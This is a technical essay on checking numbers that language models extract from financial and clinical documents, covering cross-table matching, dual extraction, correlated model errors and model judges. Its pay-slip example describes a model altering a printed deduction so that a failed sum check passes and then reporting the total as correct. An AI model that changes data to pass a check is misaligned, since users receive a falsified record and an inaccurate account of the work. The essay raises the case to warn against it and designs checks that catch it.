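The Karnataka checks could compare repeated totals because the researchers knew which tables repeated them. In most documents, software first has to work out which numbers should be equal. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that documents such as annual reports repeat more than 20% of their numerical facts. For example, the mining company BHP printed its 2024 net assets of US$49,120 million in three tables of its annual report.

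The aim is to find numbers that should be equal but are not, so searching for equal numbers would not work. Comparing every pair is slow, because the auditor's reports in the study contained 8,825 numbers on average, which makes tens of millions of pairs. Only 1,130 of those pairs referred to the same fact.

The researchers' system, CoFiTCheck, narrows the pairs down in steps:

1. A small language model computes an embedding for every number, based on the table around it.
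2. Code keeps the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5.
3. A larger model reads both tables with all the numbers hidden and decides whether the two cells describe the same fact.
4. Simple rules compare the two numbers.

Embeddings are poor at telling whether two numbers are equal, but here they mainly have to represent what a number describes. Hiding the numbers in the third step stops the model from treating equal values as proof that two cells mean the same thing.

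Pang and colleagues tested the matching on Chinese company documents, with a 7-billion-parameter model in the third step:

| | Proposed pairs that were correct | Correct pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's reports | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| Share prospectuses | 92.8% | 87.9% |
| Annual reports | 90.0% | 91.6% |

The system took 40.8 seconds per document on four consumer graphics cards. On a sample of 1,000 pairs from the third step, the best general model tested, OpenAI's o1, had an F1 score (a combination of the two measures in the table) of 77.4%, compared with 91.2% for the specially trained model. Newer general models may have closed that gap.

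Even with these good results, the system could raise many false alarms. In an average auditor's report, it would find about 980 of the 1,130 correct pairs, leaving about 150 unchecked, and propose almost 150 wrong ones. Most of the wrong pairs probably contain two different numbers, so they would look like inconsistencies. The study measured how well the system matched figures, but not how many real errors it found.

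Matched values may differ because they are reported at different precisions. XBRL International's *Handling Duplicate Facts in XBRL and Inline XBRL 1.0* gives this as a harmless reason for two versions of a fact to differ, so this comparison needs the same rounding tolerance as any other.

### When a model makes the sum come out

*LAVA*, written mostly by researchers at the Canadian bank BMO, tested rule-based checks on about 1,000 scanned mortgage documents, including pay slips, tax forms and bank statements. Business experts supplied several dozen rules. For example, the closing balance must equal the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals, and net pay must equal gross pay minus all deductions. The system used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

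Having Python run the formulas made a large difference. The table gives the share of responses that did not exactly match the reference answer:

| Kind of rule | With Python | Without Python |
|---|---|---|
| Plain arithmetic | 5% | 10% |
| Arithmetic with conditions, such as how to round | 7% | 56% |
| Several logical steps | 28% | 29% |

But Python can only add up the numbers it receives. An illustrative pay slip in the paper lists five deductions for the year so far:

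1,427.28 + 4,683.88 + 344.28 + 660.50 + 617.50 = 7,733.44

The slip itself gives the total as 7,633.44, which is 100 too low, so the model should report that the sum does not match. A model can instead satisfy the rule by changing the 660.50 deduction to 560.50. The deductions then add up to 7,633.44 and the model reports that the total is correct. Adding up the model's extracted deductions in Python would not catch the error, because it would give the same total.

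For arithmetic with conditions, 5% of *LAVA*'s responses contained values or formulas with no basis in the document, compared with 15% to 30% for simpler set-ups with the same model.

The extractor should therefore only copy what is printed on the page, and separate code should then test the relations between fields. The instructions should tell the model to return printed values even if they do not add up, and "not found" if a value is missing. A quote check on every input would have caught the invented deduction, because 560.50 does not appear on the slip. Telling a model which sum failed and asking it to try again is risky, because the easiest way to pass the check is to change a number.

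Checking fields against one another provides no evidence that they are right if the model calculated one from the others. Suppose a model overlooks the gross profit for 2024 and calculates it from revenue and cost of sales, but takes the cost of sales from the 2025 column. It gets 44,350 − 30,140 = 14,210 instead of 16,290. The three values pass the check because the model used the same formula to calculate the gross profit. If users want calculated values, the record should mark them as calculated and the check should skip them.

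Models can also include the wrong rows in a sum. The same pay slip lists earnings of 1,625.00, 32.50 and 5.94, then a subtotal of 1,663.44 and an adjustment of −38.44. The correct gross pay is 1,625.00. A model that counts the subtotal as another item and drops the minus sign gets 3,365.32, and wrongly flags the printed gross pay as incorrect. Storing the type of each row (item, subtotal or total) makes this mistake easier to avoid.

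### When the document itself does not add up

The calculation relations in an XBRL filing list the components of each total and give each component a weight. For gross profit, revenue has a weight of 1 and cost of sales a weight of −1. SEC filing rules quoted in XBRL US (2012) require such a relation wherever a company shows items together with their total.

The original XBRL software standard ignored rounding, so it would report an error in the balance sheet with debtors of €12.1 million. It also skipped a calculation if one of the figures appeared twice in the report. A newer version, Calculations 1.1, uses ranges and handles repeated figures. It still works only within a single period, so it cannot test whether an opening balance and the year's movements add up to the closing balance.

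Many failed calculations are harmless. XBRL US's *FS Calculation Check with Non Dimensional Data* (2022) names four causes. Two are legitimate, since a company may report only some of the figures for an earlier period or split a line into categories that the calculation relation does not cover. The other two are errors, either a missing or extra component in the calculation relation or a financial statement that does not add up. Since some failures are legitimate, XBRL International advises regulators not to refuse reports merely because a calculation fails.

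The same caution applies to extracted data. After a failed check, a reviewer can proceed as follows:

1. Compare every number in the relation with the page, including its sign, scale and column.
2. Look for missed rows and for subtotals that the software counted as items.
3. Read the footnotes to confirm that the relation applies. A total may include items that the table does not list.
4. If the numbers match the page and still do not add up, keep them as printed and record the size of the gap.
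5. Look for a corrected version of the document or ask whoever issued it. Store any corrected value in a separate field, with the reason for the change.

For the pay slip, the record should therefore contain the deduction of 660.50, the printed total of 7,633.44 and a note that the printed total is 100 lower than the calculated total. Replacing the total with 7,733.44 would be a guess, because the printed total could be right and one of the deductions wrong.

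Errors in the XBRL tags need separate treatment, because the printed page may be correct. The SEC's *Scaling Errors Between Entity Common Stock Shares Outstanding and Common Stock Shares* (2020) reports that some companies had tagged two share counts, one from the cover page and one from the balance sheet, that differed more than a hundredfold. The counts can differ a little because they apply to different dates, but in some filings one had three extra zeros. If a test used such a tag as its reference answer, the test would mark a model wrong for reading the page correctly.

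## Extracting twice and comparing

Dual extraction compares two separate readings of the same field. It can be used on any field, while recomputation and cross-field checks need a related figure, which many fields do not have. Medical researchers adopted dual extraction long before language models existed.

### Two people and a resolver

In a systematic review, two people fill in the same form for each trial without seeing each other's entries. They then compare the forms, discuss any differences and, if necessary, ask a third person to decide. Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* requires two people to extract outcome data independently, such as the 23 events among 118 patients, because these numbers go directly into the meta-analysis. For study characteristics, a second extractor is only "highly desirable". Either way, the team should decide in advance how to resolve disagreements.

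PRISMA, a checklist for reporting systematic reviews, is less strict. The guidance in *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* is to report how many people collected the data, whether they worked independently and how they used any automation tools. A review with a single extractor can satisfy this checklist item by reporting that it had only one.

Double extraction by people reduces errors but leaves many. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues had 100 people extract side effects from published trials and then cross-check the results. After the cross-check, the error rate per trial fell from 65% to 45% for drug trials and from 60% to 40% for trials of other treatments. One wrong number is presumably enough to make a trial count as wrong, so the rate per number would be much lower.

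Instead of extracting the data independently, a second person can check the first person's entries. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* found only one study that compared the two methods, on 30 trials. Checking produced about 22% more errors but took 49 minutes less on average. The pooled results of the six meta-analyses barely differed between the methods.

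Typing mistakes explain little of this. *Error rates of data processing methods in clinical research* reports that 0.29% of fields were wrong when people typed data into a database once, 0.14% when they entered everything twice, and 6.57% when they had to find the data in medical records. Most errors therefore arise in finding and interpreting a value, where two people with the same instructions can easily make the same mistake. For example, in *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, two trained evaluators independently labelled whether articles shared their data. An audit corrected about a third of the labels it covered, mostly because of different ideas about what counted as sharing.

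### Replacing people with models

The easiest version is to run one model twice. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run can expose a chance error, but not a misreading that the model repeats every time. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026), a study of extraction from court rulings, found that repeated runs of gpt-5.6-terra generally agreed with one another more than with other models or the reference answers.

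Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers from models to each of a set of difficult science and mathematics questions. In one set of results on the science questions, at least 80% of the answers matched in 77% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Copying a figure is far easier, so the error rate for extraction would be much lower, but a model may still take the wrong column from a confusing table on every run.

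Comparing extractions from two different models catches errors that only one of them makes. Pairing a model with a person catches more, because the person reads the page itself, while the model often reads converted text. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, the model agreed with human reviewers on 92.4% of the data and made errors in 5.2%. The person has to extract the value before seeing the model's answer, or they will be reviewing the first extraction instead of making a second one.

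Cochrane's standard calls for two people to extract the data, so two models without a person would not meet it. Cochrane allows review authors to use AI if they disclose it, keep human oversight and remain accountable for the result.

### How many agreed values are wrong

Suppose each extractor gets a share p of the fields wrong. Let j be the share of fields that both get wrong, and s the chance that two wrong answers are the same. Both are right on 1 − 2p + j of the fields (subtracting p twice removes the joint errors twice, so j has to go back in). They agree on a wrong value for js of the fields. The share of agreed values that are wrong is therefore

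js / (1 − 2p + j + js)

If errors are independent, j = p². The table compares that case with one in which the extractors often fail on the same fields. In both cases, each extractor is wrong on 5% of fields.

| Share of all fields | Independent errors (j = 0.25%, s = 30%) | Shared errors (j = 3%, s = 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% | 93% |
| Only one right | 9.5% | 4% |
| Both wrong, different values | 0.175% | 0.6% |
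| Both wrong, same value | 0.075% | 2.4% |
| Extractors agree | 90.3% | 95.4% |
| **Agreed values that are wrong** | **0.08%** | **2.5%** |

Comparing the values exposes 98.5% of each extractor's mistakes when their errors are independent, but only 52% when they share errors. Shared errors also make agreed values 30 times as likely to be wrong. They raise the agreement rate too, so a high rate can result from shared errors as well as from good extraction.

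The chance that two errors coincide, s, depends on the kind of error. Two models that each misread a digit in 48,210 will rarely return the same wrong number. But if both read the wrong column for 2025 revenue, both will return 44,350, because the income table has only one other column. Binding errors such as this, the most common kind among strong models, are therefore the most likely to coincide.

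### Two models on clinical papers

In *Collaborative Large Language Models for Automated Data Extraction in Living Systematic Reviews*, Khan, Ayub and colleagues (2024) had two models from early 2024, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, each extract 23 variables from 22 publications on ten prostate cancer trials. They developed the prompts on five of the publications and tested them on the other 17. Numbers counted as agreeing only if they matched exactly.

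| Test answers | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Models agreed | 342 | 94% |
| Models disagreed | 49 | GPT 41%, Claude 50% |
| Agreed only after seeing each other's answers | 25 of the 49 | 76% |
| Still disagreed | 24 of the 49 | GPT 18%, Claude 45% |

Agreed answers were clearly more reliable than those of either model alone, which were right about 90% of the time. But roughly 20 of the 342 agreed answers were wrong, whereas independent errors would have left both models wrong on only about four. Nearly all of these shared errors seem to have been missed values rather than false ones, since the agreed answers had a precision of 100% and a recall of 92%.

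Part of the overlap may come from the formatting step, in which GPT-4-turbo put both models' raw answers into the final format. A mistake there could have affected both. Values on which the models agreed only after reading each other's answers also deserve separate treatment, because those final answers were no longer independent.

Vivekanantha and colleagues tried the same approach with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in children and adolescents. Both models received the same PDFs and prompt. Two medical students had independently extracted the reference answers, and a surgical resident had checked them. The resident then graded each model's answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect, knowing that they came from a model.

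Both models were fully correct on 315 of the 384 fields (82%). The paper's abstract reports that at least one model was fully correct on 365 fields (95.1%), but the categories in the results table add up to only 339 (88.3%). By the table's count, a person choosing between the two answers would have no fully correct option in the other 45 fields.

GPT-5.2 was incorrect on 25 fields and Gemini on 21. If these errors had been independent, both models would have been incorrect on the same field only once or twice. They were both incorrect on 15 fields, which is 3.9% of all fields and close to the shared-error case in the table above. Six of the 15 came from a single study, so the figure could easily change with other papers. Vivekanantha and colleagues do not report how often the two wrong answers were the same, so the share of agreed values that were wrong is unknown. Both models were also partially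 correct on 28 fields, where they may have left out the same detail.

### Four models and 15,600 company filings

The most thorough test of agreement concerns financial covenants, which are conditions often included in loan contracts, such as a rule that the borrower's debt must not exceed four times its earnings. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, wanted to identify the company annual reports (Form 10-K) that state such a limit as a number. The sample had 15,600 reports from 2000 to 2025, with equal numbers of short, medium and long reports from each year.

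Four open models did the extraction: two versions of Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 35B and Nemotron 3 Super 120B. The pipeline had four steps:

1. Keyword rules selected passages, typically about 12% of a document's text.
2. Each model read the same passages with the same prompt. For every covenant, it returned the limit, the type of contract and a quote.
3. Code dropped any record whose quote it could not find in the passage. It also ignored limits that were not plain numbers and covenants that the model had linked to something other than debt.
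4. A report counted as positive if at least one record remained.

Companies sometimes attach the loan contract to a report as an exhibit. Gun first counted only covenants from the body of each report, then added those that the models had already extracted from the exhibits. Gun did not rerun the models, so the only change was the counting rule, which applied to all four.

| | Body only | Body and exhibits |
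|---|---|---|
| Reports marked positive, by model | 20.0–22.2% | 22.8–24.8% |
| Reports on which two models disagree, by pair | 5.3–6.2% | 5.4–6.2% |
| Reports on which all four agree | 89.2% | 88.9% |

The share of reports classified as positive rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, while disagreement within each pair changed by at most 0.30 points. Most of the rise came from reports where the models changed their answers together. In 310 reports, all four switched from negative to positive, and their shared answer was nearly always wrong before the switch and right after it.

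The rule also affects a conclusion that a researcher might publish. The share of reports with a numerical limit rose by about 13 percentage points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 when counting only the body, but by less than 8 when including exhibits. The models' results agreed on the trend under either rule.

### What all four models missed

Gun then had two stronger models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read 420 of the reports in full, including the exhibits. They agreed on 410, and Gun decided the other ten. The four original models were right on 138 of the 140 reports they had all marked as positive, but the review found a limit in 16 of the 220 they had all marked as negative.

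After weighting the sample and adding 50 known misses from a separate check, Gun estimates that about 5% of the unanimous negatives state a limit, with a plausible range of 2.5% to 9.2%. By the same estimate, all four models missed the limit in about one in eight of the reports that state one. A pipeline that sent only disagreements to a person would not have flagged these reports for review.

All 16 misses in the sample had causes that the four models shared:

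| Cause | Misses |
|---|---|
| The prompt did not ask for this kind of clause | 8 |
| The keyword rules had not selected the passage | 5 |
| The limit was a formula, which the code did not count as a number | 2 |
| The code rejected a genuine quote | 1 |

In the last case, the contract required a minimum interest coverage ratio of 2:1, and all four models extracted it correctly. The sentence ran across a page break, and each model quoted it without the page number and running header in the middle. The code could not find the quote and dropped all four records, so the four results agreed on a wrong answer.

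The 5% estimate depends on which clauses count. Half of the misses were clauses that Gun wanted to count but had not asked the models to record, such as a rule that a company must pay its revolving loan down to zero for thirty days each year. The estimate falls to about 1% if it includes only ordinary covenants, which the borrower must meet at every test date. The readers were also language models, and could both have overlooked a limit. To check their answers, Gun labelled 30 clauses without seeing them, and agreed with the readers on 24, disagreed on two and left four undecided.

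### Why comparing cannot reveal a shared error

Gun's explanation takes two lines of algebra. Write each extracted value Z as the correct value Y, plus an error c that both extractors share, plus an error e that belongs to one extractor alone:

Z₁ = Y + c + e₁

Z₂ = Y + c + e₂

Subtracting one from the other gives

Z₁ − Z₂ = e₁ − e₂

The shared error c cancels out of the difference. Suppose OCR software misreads revenue of 48,210 as 48,120, and two models copy the wrong number exactly from the converted text. Then c = −90, both individual errors are zero, and the difference is zero. The correct value Y also cancels, so the difference doesn't depend on the true revenue. The same holds for yes-or-no answers, except that an error flips the answer instead of adding to it.

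Adding more extractors does not help if they all share c, and neither does a more sophisticated statistical method. When all four extractors found no limit in a report, the Dawid–Skene model, a standard method for estimating accuracy from agreement alone, estimated a chance below 0.01% that the report stated one. Reading the reports put that chance at about 5%. The model assumes that extractors err independently, so it treats an error common to all four as the truth.

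### Different models, similar mistakes

Even models that don't share a pipeline tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, so better models may have a larger proportion of their mistakes in common, even if they make fewer overall.

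Gun found a similar pattern on company documents. Twelve models from nine developers judged whether 500 documents mentioned a debt covenant that bound the company. In a typical pair, both models differed from a stronger model's answer on the same document 5.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Some documents are hard for every model, and the stronger model also made mistakes, but correcting seven of those mistakes barely changed the figure.

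Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how much it helps to combine models from different families, such as Qwen and Llama. They tested 15 open models on claims that were either true or false and looked for cases where two models accepted the same false claim. The share of joint errors follows from each model's error rate and the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors:

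j = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of the false claims with one method, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with a second. Both methods used small classifiers applied to the models' internal activations, not their written answers, so the result may not apply exactly to extraction.

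Under the formula, a more diverse pair can be worse if the new extractor is less accurate. If two extractors are each wrong on 5% of fields and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 2.0% of fields. Replacing one of them with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, but if the new model is wrong on 10% of fields, both are wrong on 2.2%.

### Making the second extractor more independent

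Since many shared errors come from the pipeline, changing only the model leaves them in place. A better design also changes what the second extractor reads and the instructions it follows:

| Change for the second extractor | Shared error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Whole document instead of selected passages | A value outside the selected text |
| Page image instead of converted text | A misread digit, a shifted column or a lost heading |
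| Instructions written separately from the same definition | An ambiguous or incomplete request |
| Different model family | A misreading typical of one family |
| Different checking rules | A correct value that code rejected |

Gun's two readers combined several of these changes. They read whole reports and answered the research question directly, and so found what the other four models had missed. Nobody has yet measured how much each change contributes. Reading whole documents costs more, so some users may want to reserve it for the most important fields.

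Adding a different model can still catch many errors that the other models share. In 56 reports, all four models extracted a covenant but labelled it as something other than debt, usually as a capital requirement set by a regulator. The prompt may have contributed to this, because its description of such requirements used terms that also occur in loan covenants. Gun then added Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, with the same prompt and passages. It classified the covenant correctly in 41 of the 56 reports, so a comparison that included it would have flagged those 41.

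Software should also compare the values before any checking rule removes them. In the page-break case, the final answers were all "no limit", but the raw output of all four models contained the ratio of 2:1. When several extractors return the same value and a checking rule then discards it, the rule should be checked as carefully as the value.

### What disagreement is good for

Disagreement is still an easy way to find values to check. In the study by Khan and colleagues, each model was wrong on at least half of the fields where the two differed, compared with 6% of those where they agreed. A reviewer who starts with the disagreements will therefore find errors much faster than one who reads fields at random, but someone also has to check a sample of the values on which the models agree.

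When one extractor returns a number and another returns a blank, the reviewer should check the disagreement carefully, starting with the quote from the extractor that returned the number. In 48 of the 60 cases where Gun's four models disagreed about whether a report stated a limit, the report did state one. The models evidently missed values more often than they invented them, so a majority vote for "not found" would often have been wrong. This pattern may not hold for models that tend to fill empty fields.

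Two models can also miss the same thing. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (Eicher and da Silva, 2026) had two models decide separately which studies belonged in a review. On a test sample, the models agreed on 51 of 53 studies and were right on 47 of the 51. They wrongly rejected the other four.

For the later extraction, Eicher and da Silva gave disputed fields to a third model, which had to support every positive answer with a word-for-word quote. In 347 of its 1,545 decisions, the model proposed a positive answer without such a quote, so the answer became negative. A third model can resolve many disputes this way, but it doesn't check the fields where the first two agree.

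It helps to compare each field separately. In *QuanReview* (2026), software accepted a record without review only when a person and a model had annotated it the same way, which happened for 971 records (23.6%). When reviewers settled the remaining conflicts, they mostly agreed with one another on the quantity, less on its unit, and least on the type of event it described. Comparing whole records would hide that the number itself was often not in dispute.

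Repeated disagreement on one field often means that the instructions are unclear. The court study had a field for why the police had stopped a driver. Neither the human annotators nor the models could agree whether erratic driving belonged under suspected intoxication or a traffic violation. A third opinion would only have been another guess. The researchers' remedy is to look at the evidence, write a more explicit rule and extract the field again. A field called "patients" also needs a more explicit rule, because one extractor may enter the 118 in the trial arm and another the 64 who had a symptom score.

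## Using a language model as the checker

In dual extraction, a second model reads the document and produces its own value. A model can instead receive a finished value and decide whether it is right. There are three common ways to set this up:

| Set-up | What the checker sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The document, the request and its own answer | The same answer or a revised one |
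| Model judge | The value, the field's definition and the passage it came from | Supported, contradicted or not enough evidence |
| Search for errors | A whole document, usually with a list of things to check | A yes or no, or a list of suspected errors |

Unlike a similarity score, a language model judge can consider a footnote that changes the meaning of a column. But its verdict is also model output and can be wrong. The judge that Guan and colleagues compared with FinVerify was often wrong.

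### Asking the model to review its own answer

The early evidence was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but their software used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, and people extracting new data don't have those answers.

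Reasoning models often check their work before they reply, but they rarely change their answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tracked what eight reasoning models did after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of the later checks confirmed the answer the model already had, and mostly under 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The checks raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

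Asking a model to recheck its answer works best when it can test the answer against clear conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to verify. Rechecking raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy from 78.6% to 92.7% and almost never made a correct answer wrong. But on a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a wrong answer on 12.75% of the questions and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 13.25%.

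Part of the problem is that models treat their own text differently from a user's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For 14 models without a reasoning mode, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in their own reply. Reviewing in a fresh conversation may not solve the problem, because when Tsui presented models' real mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

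None of these tests involved copying figures from a document, where the model can reread the source. When asked to review its first answer in the sepsis study, Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied many values it had left out. Self-review is therefore worth trying for missed values. It is a weaker check on binding errors, because a model that has mistaken one kind of debt for another will probably do so again when it rereads the line.

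Self-review can also introduce errors into correct answers. *What to Format and How* (2026) tested document formatting and found that models reviewing their own work reported violations in correctly formatted text. Retrying only the steps that software had recorded as failed was safer. An extraction system should therefore keep the first value and treat any revision as a disagreement to resolve.

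### A different model as the judge

A different model can find errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 according to the run logs. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The records of the same-model reviews are incomplete, so comparisons with them are less certain.

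*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) compared several ways to use more computing power on a judge, testing them on 300 real-world claims. For each claim, every judge received the same passages, some gathered by fact-checkers for that claim and some for other claims. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

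In one of the methods, called a Tribunal, two model roles propose quotes for or against the claim, and code confirms that the quotes are genuine. Another model role, the auditor, then reads each quote without being told what it is supposed to show. Code derives the verdict from the quotes that the auditor interprets the same way as the role that proposed them, and gives no verdict if there are none.

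The table counts every verdict except "not enough information" as a decision:

| Procedure | Correct verdicts, of 300 | Decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 203 | 50 |
| One judge, 27 billion parameters | 156 | 146 | 28 |
| Majority of five readings, 9 billion | 196 | 212 | 49 |
| Tribunal, 9 billion in every role | 164 | 166 | 36 |
| Tribunal, 27 billion in every role | 156 | 153 | 32 |

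The larger judge gave fewer correct verdicts because it often left claims undecided. For example, it did not confirm that two named men had gone to jail for throwing bacon at a mosque, because the passage described the case without their names. The researchers had developed the prompt with the smaller judge and switched off reasoning for all models, so the larger judge might do better with a different set-up. Leaving claims undecided could even be an advantage when checking extracted numbers, because a person can review those cases, and the larger judge made 28 wrong decisions compared with the smaller judge's 50.

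The extra roles were no better than repeated readings. When the smaller judge kept its own verdict unless the Tribunal reached a decision, it got 195 claims right, about the same as the majority of five at a similar cost. The outcome depended mainly on the auditor's model, and changing the models that proposed quotes had little effect. Choosing an auditor from another developer did not make the errors more independent. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge and a Gemma judge were both wrong on 124 claims, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115.

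Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant passages, leaving only those gathered for other claims. The smaller judge still returned a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, the larger on 21 and the smaller Tribunal on 38. Some of the remaining passages happened to be relevant, but others were not. For example, the Tribunal labelled the claim that a year of being vegan saves 365 animals as refuted, citing a genuine quote about a prank website called React 365, which shared only the number with the claim.

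### Searching financial statements for planted errors

A checker can also search a document without being given a particular value to check. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) tested whether models can tell if a company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement are consistent. Panda built the statements from the XBRL data of 43 large US companies and planted one error at a time, changing a single figure by 0.5% to 25%. Some errors broke a sum. Others broke a link between two statements or two years, such as the match between net income and the figure at the top of the cash flow statement. The rest simply changed a figure by a set percentage.

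The full collection has 1,985 cases. The main comparison used 43 sets of statements without errors and 62 with an error. Each model received a checklist of relations to test and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences. It had to report whether there was an error, where it was and why.

| Checker | Planted errors detected | False alarms on clean statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
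| Seven models: MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, two Claude 4.6 models (Sonnet and Opus) and three GPT-5 versions (5.2, 5.4 and 5.5) | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Code with 15 fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% |

Seven models reported an error in every case, so their verdicts did not distinguish correct statements from faulty ones. A test with only faulty statements would have given all seven a perfect score.

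Panda read GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that the arithmetic was correct in 39. For Cisco, the model added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The shortened statement left out the other current assets. A calculator would not have prevented the error, because the model had assumed that the list was complete.

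The prompt encouraged models to assume that a list was complete, because one item on its checklist was whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets. Panda has written a version with an instruction not to assume this, but has not yet used it to compare the models. The false-alarm rates therefore apply only to this prompt and these shortened statements, and could be much lower on complete statements.

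Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was also partly due to the test's design. A planted error could turn $532 million into $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, and the model sometimes cited the decimals as evidence. When Panda rounded the planted figures, detection fell to 79.0%, still without a false alarm. The test had only 43 clean cases, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8.2%. At that upper limit, if 20 of 1,000 records contained an error, the checker would find about 16 of them and flag about 80 correct records.

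Two newer Claude models raised a false alarm on every clean case, though running them through a different interface may have contributed. Anyone who changes a checker's model or settings should retest it on clean records.

### Numeric errors in longer documents

The benchmark FinED-Bench sets a harder task. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (August 2026), He, Gu and colleagues planted 4,123 errors of 15 kinds in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. The checker receives each document with definitions and examples of the errors. It must list each error's type and the exact text that contains it, and an answer counts only if both are right.

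The results for the four kinds of numeric error were:

| Error | GPT-4o: errors found | GPT-4o: reports that were correct | Qwen3-14B: errors found | Qwen3-14B: reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit, such as hours instead of days | 90.0% | 73.9% | 61.6% | 78.7% |
| Missing number | 74.4% | 54.9% | 40.7% | 73.8% |
| Two figures that disagree | 60.0% | 9.5% | 23.2% | 17.6% |
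| Wrong calculation | 22.2% | 6.3% | 12.6% | 42.9% |

Both models did best on units, which a reader can often judge from the sentence alone, and worst on calculations. In one example, which code would have caught, the figures for annual hip implant demand did not add up to the printed total because one had lost a digit. Only about one in ten of GPT-4o's reports of disagreeing figures was correct, although some of the others may describe a real error under the wrong label.

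GPT-4o may have found the planted errors more easily because it also created them and helped filter them before experts reviewed them. Both models are old. On a small English set, GPT-5 found 50.0% of all errors, and 57.3% of its reports were correct, but there are no separate figures for numbers. Two finance students who checked a sample of the main set found only 44% to 61% of the errors, depending on the category, but about 84% of their reports were correct.

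Reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's F1 score, which combines the two measures in the table, from 27.2% to 43.2%. Models that checked for all error types at once, with examples to follow, averaged an F1 of 30.6% when they read the whole document and 20.1% when they read it in pieces. Models still had difficulty with very long documents and most often missed errors in the middle.

### Where a model adds something to code

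In Panda's test, the program with 15 rules had the opposite weakness to most of the models. It raised no false alarms but detected only about half of the errors. When Panda extended it to 30 rules, including some for incomplete lists, it detected every error but also flagged every clean statement. The program had no information about whether each rule applied to the items shown.

That is a question about meaning, and a model can help to answer it. Others of the same kind are:

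- Does a heading that spans several columns apply to this one?
- Do "turnover" in one table and "revenue" in another mean the same item?
- Does the number after "±" give the standard deviation or the standard error?
- Does a table of trial results cover every patient or only those who completed treatment?

Fixed rules can answer these questions when a report's layout and wording are predictable, but not in every report. Once the questions are answered, code can reliably do the remaining comparison and arithmetic.

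### A design that divides the work

The following design gives the model only the questions about meaning:

1. Code assigns an identifier to every cell, heading and note in the table, and hides the numbers in the cells.
2. A model proposes which headings, notes and statement of units apply to the cell that the value came from. It answers with identifiers, so code can confirm that they exist.
3. A separate model call acts as auditor. It sees the proposed labels and notes and a list of possible fields, but not which field the extractor filled. It picks a field or answers "none" or "cannot tell".
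4. For each sum that code could test, a model states whether the items shown make up the whole total.
5. Code reads the number from the cell, applies the sign and scale, and compares it with the extracted value. It then tests the sums whose items are complete.
6. Code accepts the value if the auditor picked the requested field and every test passed. It rejects the value if the field or the number differs. If an answer is missing or uncertain, or only a sum fails, it abstains.

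Hiding the numbers prevents the model from choosing rows because they add up to the expected total. Pang and colleagues hid numbers for a similar reason when matching them across tables. The auditor's list should include entries likely to be confused with the correct one, such as the same item in the previous year.

Suppose the requested field is revenue for 2025 in the income table:

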